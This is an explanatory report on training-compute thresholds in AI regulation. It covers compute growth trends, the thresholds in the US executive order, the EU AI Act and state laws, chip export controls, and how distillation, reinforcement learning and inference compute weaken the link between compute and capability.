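Epoch AI, which Sevilla co-founded, now publishes the growth figures on a dashboard. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000-fold. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, but developers of closed models may have done larger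 runs without disclosing them.

Developers have achieved this growth by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that length around 2027. Unless developers then add chips faster, the growth of training compute will slow.

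### The argument for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute was the best available metric for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a regulator's attention. Their central claim is that compute correlates with capability. More capable models are more useful to people who want to cause harm, and people rely on them more widely, so their failures do more damage. Critics dispute how closely risk follows compute, and Heim and Koessler accept that the relationship may weaken if developers change their methods.

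They also argue on practical grounds that compute is a single number a developer can easily work out before training, and that it is hard to stay under a threshold without making the model less capable.

Heim and Koessler also value compute because outsiders can check it. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long without inspecting the customer's data or model. The DeepSeek figures suggest that this kind of check is better for setting an upper limit than for finding the actual total. DeepSeek's pre-training chip-hours show that the run used at most about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, but an inspector would have needed to know the utilisation to learn that the actual total was below 10^25.

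Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that chip rental cost about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26. These estimates rest on optimistic assumptions and exclude staff and experiments. The cost of a given run also falls over time, since Epoch AI finds that the performance bought per dollar of AI chip spending has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for five years, the $70 million run would cost less than $10 million, and a fixed threshold would affect many more developers.

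The alternatives Heim and Koessler considered are more closely tied to risk but harder to use. Estimating risk directly requires experts to imagine many scenarios with little historical evidence, and they may miss the important ones. Capability tests cannot easily prove that a model lacks an ability, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Effective compute adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if matching its performance with the older methods would have taken four times the compute used to train the older model. Researchers had not agreed on which measure of performance to use, so Heim and Koessler recommended effective compute only for companies' internal use.

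They would use a compute threshold only to select models for closer scrutiny, and would base the safeguards on tests and risk assessments. A regulator may require some precautions from the start, such as protection against theft, but the developer should be able to drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether contamination exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full assessment only if it does.

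They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. A small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright as easily as a large one. Their approach also leaves the hardest decisions to capability tests, which they describe as immature. A regulator can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but still needs tests good enough to find a problem.

### What compute made visible

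Measuring compute made it possible to track how fast companies were scaling up and to compare that with the world's supply of chips. Frontier training runs have grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates continued, the largest runs would take a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is also rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending includes the cost of serving users, so it reflects demand as well as competition to train larger models.

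The same figures drew attention to how few organisations could afford to take part. In 2018, OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy. Training costs have since risen about 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute because chips keep getting cheaper, but fast enough to exclude most universities and small companies. Even so, Epoch AI finds that the leading developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, though they may take a much larger share within a few years. Their growth would then depend on how quickly the world can build more chips and data centres.

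Finally, compute gave governments a way to ask for notice before a powerful model exists. A developer that is about to train one has already reserved the chips and knows roughly how many operations it will use. Notice has to come at this planning stage because training may leave little time. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for V3 would have needed more than five months to perform 10^25 operations. But Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and would take about six hours if all of it worked on one run at 30% utilisation. A data centre of that scale takes about two years to build, so a government that monitors construction can learn of the capacity long before it knows what a developer will train there.

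## How 10^25 and 10^26 operations became legal thresholds

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Within six weeks, in December, EU negotiators settled on 10^25 for the AI Act. The EU threshold is still in force. Biden's successor revoked the order, but American lawmakers continued to use 10^26.

### The American reporting threshold

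Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model, but a company developing a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's parameters and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for harmful behaviour. These included any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself.

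The order defined these models partly by size, as having "at least tens of billions of parameters", but used compute to decide who had to report. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, the duty applied above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Because integer operations counted too, a developer could not avoid reporting by switching number formats.

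Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines in one data centre could together perform 10^20 operations per second. At 30% utilisation, such a cluster takes about 39 days to perform 10^26 operations. The government would therefore have known where a company could train a covered model that quickly.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are narrow and usually much smaller than language models, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. At least one had already passed 10^23. In July 2023, the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University had described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual formula. An American reporting rule might not have applied to its developers, but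 the lower threshold was within the range of existing biological models, while no language model then known had reached 10^26.

The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 that kept the 10^26 threshold. It had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The European presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Compute serves as evidence of these capabilities, and the model's provider, usually its developer, may dispute the presumption.

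According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't postpone them by objecting.

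Those duties include evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware against attack. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some other requirements, such as keeping technical documentation for the authorities, but they lose those exemptions if the model is subject to these duties.

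The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the criteria it must consider. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute. The others include the kinds of input and output a model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

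Annex XIII thus lists most of the rival metrics in use since 2019. Apart from the presumption about business users, it gives no values or weights for them. This lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that used little compute, but it also means that a developer below 10^25 operations cannot calculate whether its model will be designated.

### Two smaller thresholds in the 2025 guidelines

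The Act's lighter duties, on documentation and copyright, apply to every general-purpose model, but the Act gives no compute figure for identifying these models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

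The Commission explains that 10^23 operations is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, which connects the figure to recital 98. A model with exactly a billion parameters would need almost 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23. GPT-3 exceeds the figure, but GPT-2 falls far short despite having more than a billion parameters. The figure is only an indicator, because a model above it may be too specialised to count and a more versatile one below it may still qualify.

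Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10^24, about as much as DeepSeek used to train V3. Fine-tuning usually takes far less, so nearly all companies that adapt a model stay below this threshold. Those above it need to document only their changes and any new training data.

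The one-third rule spares small businesses, but it measures a modification by the compute used. A company that removes a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning may change the risk much more than one that uses far more compute to teach it Finnish. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act.

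### Why these numbers

European lawmakers wanted the Act's threshold to cover the most advanced models of the day. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such models may pose new risks because "they are pushing the state of the art". When negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, the Commission said that 10^25 operations covered GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. Neither the Act nor the order bases its threshold on an estimate of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

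*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts four models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2023, though this count is uncertain because it includes the rough estimate for GPT-4. The largest was Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. The European threshold of 10^25 was therefore about a fifth of the largest known training run, and the American threshold of 10^26 was about twice that run. The executive order does not explain the choice of 10^26, but a threshold above every known model suited a rule meant to give the government notice of the next generation.

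The tenfold difference also determined which companies could expect to deal with regulators. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted both thresholds into money at 2024 prices. He arrived at about the same chip rental costs as Heim and Koessler, then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the totals to about $10 million for 10^25 operations and $104 million for 10^26. Very few companies had spent $100 million on one run, but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including the French company Mistral. Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had anticipated.

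### Should the European number rise or fall?

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. These can justify either lowering or raising the threshold. If better algorithms let developers reach GPT-4's abilities with a quarter of the compute, a threshold meant to catch models of that ability should fall to a quarter of its current level. But a threshold meant to catch the most advanced models should rise if the largest training runs have grown fiftyfold.

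The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study of this choice, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). It recommends using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It advises against trying to track a fixed level of capability, because this gets harder as algorithms improve. It also proposes regular reviews and suggests that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run.

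This advice keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but a model does not become safer when more capable models appear. If GPT-4's abilities justified close supervision in 2023, a model with the same abilities still carries much of the same risk in 2026, unless society is now better protected or experience has shown that the risk was small. Raising the threshold makes more sense if regulators are mainly concerned about abilities that nobody has yet had a chance to study.

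Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, experts and EU governments were urging the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold. Tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months, but the Commission had not committed to a change. The EU then amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus package. The National Law Review reported that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The consolidated text of 27 July still sets the threshold at 10^25.

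On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California adds a money test

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud computing prices at the start of training. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but the $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation.

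On Clark's estimates, the 10^26-operation test and the $100 million test began at almost the same point. They would soon have diverged, because chip performance per dollar has been rising about 49% a year. After two years at that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $47 million, and a developer would need roughly 2.1 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The money test would have raised the effective compute threshold every year without any decision by a regulator. That would have protected smaller developers as training became cheaper, but it would also have removed models from the law's coverage without any change in their abilities.

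The bill also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That much compute cost about $31 million at 2024 prices, so nearly any fine-tuning that exceeded the compute threshold would also have exceeded the cost threshold.

SB 1047 would have required much more than the executive order did. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, strong cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. From 2026, the developer would also have needed an outside audit every year.

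Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether people used a system in a high-risk setting.

The objection about small models correctly describes what the bill would have missed, and the executive order included a separate threshold for biological models to address the same problem. But the objection is a reason to add other tests, and does not show that the largest models needed less supervision. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower California law that again used 10^26.

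### New York, Illinois and the export rule

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same two thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million of compute. It also covered distilled versions of such models if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A 10^26 threshold alone would usually miss these versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The main duties now fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

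Revenue is a developer-level threshold, the type that Bommasani and colleagues consider generally undesirable for AI. A company can determine early whether the law applies to it, but a well-funded laboratory with few customers could train a very large model and avoid the heavier duties.

Illinois has since enacted its own law. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The states have moved away from SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

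The federal government used 10^26 again in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule published in January 2025, days before Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send the parameters of closed models above the threshold to much of the world. It exempted open models, whose parameters anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, since restricting their export would achieve little if foreigners could download a better model for free. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it.

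| Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Money test | Main duty | Who can change the number | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None | Report training, security and test results | Secretary of Commerce | No longer in force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | European Commission | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
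| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 (indicator) | None | Documentation and copyright policy | European Commission | In use since August 2025; not binding |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audit | State agency, from 2027 | Never became law; veto in September 2024 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26, closed models only | None | Licence to export parameters | Commerce Department | Never enforced; withdrawal announced in May 2025 |
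| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developer revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State legislature | Law since December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

### How many models the thresholds will cover

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They began with all the compute the world devotes to AI. To estimate its annual growth, they averaged a 6.3-fold rate from historical data with a 3.4-fold rate from a separate forecast, giving the forecast three times as much weight. The result was about 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for models released in 2027 and 2028.

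The researchers then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had received 90% of the compute, and models in the next tenfold band had received 8.6%. The researchers assumed that this pattern would continue. They also had to guess the largest model's share of a year's training compute, so they let it vary from 5% to 50%. A 50% share leaves room for at most two models of that size, and a 5% share leaves room for 20. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, drawing models at random until each band's compute ran out.

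Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence and a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. The median forecast for new models above the European threshold of 10^25 rises every year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028.

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and two with more than 10^26. It had added six of the 30 in the previous two months. At that rate, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, above the forecast's median of 45 but within its range of 32 to 64. For the end of 2026, the forecast's range is 51 to 119.

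The method also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but the researchers had used data from those years to set the model's assumptions, so the match is weaker support than it seems. The database includes only models that are widely used, highly cited or otherwise notable, so the true total is probably higher.

The number of models above 10^25 operations differs from the number under EU supervision. Some Chinese models never reach the European market, and some image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. One company may also account for many models, so 165 models could mean fewer than 165 companies for the Commission to supervise. But companies that heavily modify existing models could add to the total.

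Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Every three months, a regulator might announce that the rules apply to any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. The median forecast is that this would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, close to the number that Erben and colleagues recommend. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold today would be about 5 × 10^25, five times the EU's. A developer would know the threshold at the start of each quarter, but perhaps not when it first budgeted for the run.

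### When manufacturers design to a number

The clearest example of a company designing a product around a compute-related threshold comes from American export controls on chips. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so the data-rate condition was meant to single out chips suited to supercomputers.

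Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It could perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the H800 by reducing the newer H100's data rate from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 in China because the restriction applied only to chips that met both conditions.

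The rule's limit on connection speed was a real handicap, but customers could partly work around it. DeepSeek, which trained V3 on H800s, wrote software that let the chips calculate while they exchanged data.

In October 2023, the Commerce Department dropped the condition on data exchange. Any chip with a processing score of at least 4,800 now needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800. The department also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip, so that manufacturers could not avoid the limit by selling several small, powerful chips to be used together. Chips that scored between 2,400 and 4,800 could still fall under the controls if their performance density was high enough.

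Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368. It was much slower at calculation than the H800 but had fast memory and a full-speed connection of 900 gigabytes per second, which made it useful for running finished models. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, this time because of the chip's memory and connection speeds.

Each revision closed one gap, and Nvidia then found the most valuable chip the new formula allowed. Staying below 10^25 or 10^26 operations is harder for a developer, because training compute contributes directly to what a model can do. The developer gains only if it can replace the missing compute with something the law does not count.

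## Where training compute and capability come apart

Developers have four main substitutes for training compute: better algorithms, training on the outputs of a stronger model, more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. They mostly use these to save money or improve their models, not because of any law, but each makes a model's compute total a less reliable guide to what it can do.

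### Better algorithms

Researchers express progress in algorithms as a saving in compute. They often include better training text as well as better model designs.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effects of better training text and better model design separately. They trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 training operations, the better text had the same effect as increasing compute 12-fold, and the better model designs had the same effect as increasing it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

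These runs used a millionth of the compute of a 10^25-operation run. Patel and Han suspect that large models gain less from carefully chosen text because they have spare capacity. They also think many new designs helped mainly by stopping very large runs from failing, which an experiment on small models cannot measure.

The companies that train frontier models could measure efficiency at full scale, but they rarely publish the results. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) guesses how they do it, using invented numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It knows how performance rose with compute under its 2025 methods, so it calculates that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. The 2026 methods are therefore about three times as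 efficient. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year come from calculations like this.

The result depends on the size of the training runs, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25.

The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model trained with 10^25 operations three years earlier, if each rate held for all three years.

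| Source of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| Doubling every nine months, from *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* | 2.5-fold | 6 × 10^23 |
| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10-fold | 10^22 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 150. Nobody has shown that the rumoured rate lasted for three years, but even the lowest rate would let a developer match the older model with less than a sixth of its compute.

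Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same material from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Its chart plots loss against date, so it cannot separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger runs. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offered the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of compute at once.

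On either explanation, pre-training has not stalled. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws assumed that greater capability would come from pre-training, just as evidence suggested that it "may be hitting a wall". The problem for those laws in 2026 is instead that the number of operations used in pre-training no longer indicates how much capability it produces.

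### Distillation

Distillation lets a developer use a stronger "teacher" model to train a "student" model without repeating the teacher's training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that this and similar ways of reusing models can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten.

Some of their evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA, which learned from a version of Llama 2, took a fiftieth of its teacher's. Neither figure shows that the student matched its teacher. In one comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 2.5 times less compute than ordinary ones. Reductions of about tenfold at equal performance come from reinforcement learning experiments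 in which new agents learned from older ones. All these examples predate the teachers available in 2026, so the current reduction could be quite different.

A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it private, and sell only a student model below it. Pistillo and Villalobos find that the EU's AI Act does not address this kind of reuse. They propose counting a student as above the threshold whenever its teacher is. Alternatively, lawmakers could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Either rule would require the regulator to know which model taught which, even when the two belong to different companies.

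Developers can also add parameters to a model they have already trained and then train it further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20–76% of training compute, depending on the method.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning is part of training, and the EU's threshold counts the compute it uses. Reinforcement learning still weakens the relationship between compute and capability, because an operation used for it can improve a model much more than one used for pre-training.

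Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not register this later stage at all. Anthropic compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

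| Model | Pre-training loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Heim and Koessler's case for compute depends on a correlation between loss and capability that does not hold for these models.

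*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The rest has other sources, including the extra compute o3 uses to reason at length before each answer.

Developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to make good use of much more reinforcement learning. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less total compute than the older GPT-4.5, because additional training after pre-training brought larger gains. Epoch AI expected total training compute to rise again with the next generation.

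American law was less clear than the EU's about whether later training counts. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They chose this figure because, under the Chinchilla scaling law, about 14.4% more compute reduces loss by 2%, the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. The rule would have excluded most fine-tuning but probably included the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which took nearly a fifth as much compute as pre-training. However, a rule based on loss is a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which can raise capability without reducing loss.

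Kaplan's article responded to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Anthropic objected that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

### More computation for each answer

A user can improve a model's results without further training by letting it reason for longer, or by asking for many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos consider a model whose size and training text are balanced as in the Chinchilla experiment. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute on each request makes it perform about as well as a model trained with 100 times as much compute.

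For most tasks, the benefit of more inference compute levels off there. In mathematics and coding, it continues, and using 100,000 to a million times as much compute per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute. A program can often check answers in these fields, so one correct answer among thousands of attempts is enough. In one coding test, a thousandfold increase in inference compute reduced the training compute needed by a factor of more than 100.

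A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold, has about 204 billion parameters if it is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. It uses two operations per parameter for each token it generates, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 operations. That is roughly a second's work for one of the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used, at 30% utilisation. If the user allows 1,000 times as much computation, the answer takes a quarter of an hour. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it is then about as good as an answer from a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, as many as the largest known training run used, though the total that counts towards the EU's threshold is still 5 × 10^24.

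This is uneconomical for a company with many customers. The larger model would have ten times as many parameters, so an ordinary answer from it would cost ten times as much as one from the small model. But an extended answer from the small model costs 1,000 times as much as its ordinary one. After about 1.2 billion answers, the extra inference would cost as much as the developer had saved on training. A popular chatbot could reach that number within days. The small model would be far cheaper for a group looking for flaws in one piece of software, which might need only a few thousand answers.

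The estimates come from work published before reasoning models became common, and the amount of inference compute needed to replace a given amount of training compute varies by task. Inference is also getting easier to supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Pistillo and Villalobos would add the equivalent training compute to a model's legal total, which would put the model in the example at 5 × 10^26. But a developer does not always control how a model runs. *Beyond Training* stresses that the developer, the company that hosts the model and the user may all be different parties. Cloud companies can identify a customer who rents thousands of chips for months much more easily than one who sends a stream of small automated requests.

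### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked with Kaplan on the scaling laws, wrote that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that some took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms. He expected progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

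McCandlish's post gives no total for any model and does not explain how Anthropic counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that he confirmed in a later message that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. It remains unclear how Anthropic counts synthetic data or a larger teacher model. If some of the models are students of a much larger one, and Anthropic left out the larger model's compute, that omission partly explains their low totals.

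It is also unclear which models the statement covers. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series but now thought some Opus models were below 10^26. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts Opus at around 10^26.

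Anthropic had made a similar disclosure in March 2025, when it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At Heim and Koessler's prices, $30 million would pay for about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American ones. The 2026 statement shows that a company can stay at the frontier while most of its releases remain below 10^26. In 2025, people could still assume that later Claude models would pass that level, because Anthropic said that future models would be much bigger. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 for American rules.

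backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for proposed international agreements to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less compute, a secret project can train it on a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide.

### Harm from small models

Some harms don't require a frontier model. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied what people could do with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. A 30-billion-parameter model would reach the EU's training-compute threshold only if it were trained on about 56 trillion tokens, and even the small Qwen3 models were trained on only 36 trillion.

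Puri, a researcher at RAND, analyzed the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard. Over a year, the model size needed to average 35% across six benchmarks fell about tenfold. Puri acknowledges that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests, so performance in practical use may have improved less.

The main part of the study estimates how much computation somebody would need to carry out four kinds of campaign with AI:

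- a fraud by email modelled on one that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015
- the production of about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail
- telephone fraud with a cloned voice that replies in real time
- a disinformation campaign the size of one around the Brexit referendum, in which 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets

Puri measured the computation small models used to produce text, images and speech on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Puri then simulated campaigns, varying the number and length of messages and the size of the model, and multiplied the upper estimates by ten to allow for tasks the study had left out. Even then, ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been fast enough for every simulated campaign.

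These figures concern the cost of running models, so they don't prove that a small model would succeed at fraud or persuasion. Puri cites other experiments that make such success plausible. In one, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised fake faces from an even smaller model only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

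Governments could try to restrict much smaller amounts of compute, but Puri finds that this would also catch ordinary research and business. The study compares disinformation campaigns with five legitimate uses and concludes that every one of these uses needs more computation than any campaign, though its own figures do not quite support this. With the study's ranges for message count, message length and model size, the Brexit campaign takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, while transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre takes at most 10^14. But predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18, and training a system that recommends advertisements takes 10^18 to 10^19, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would still stop many legitimate projects.

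### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

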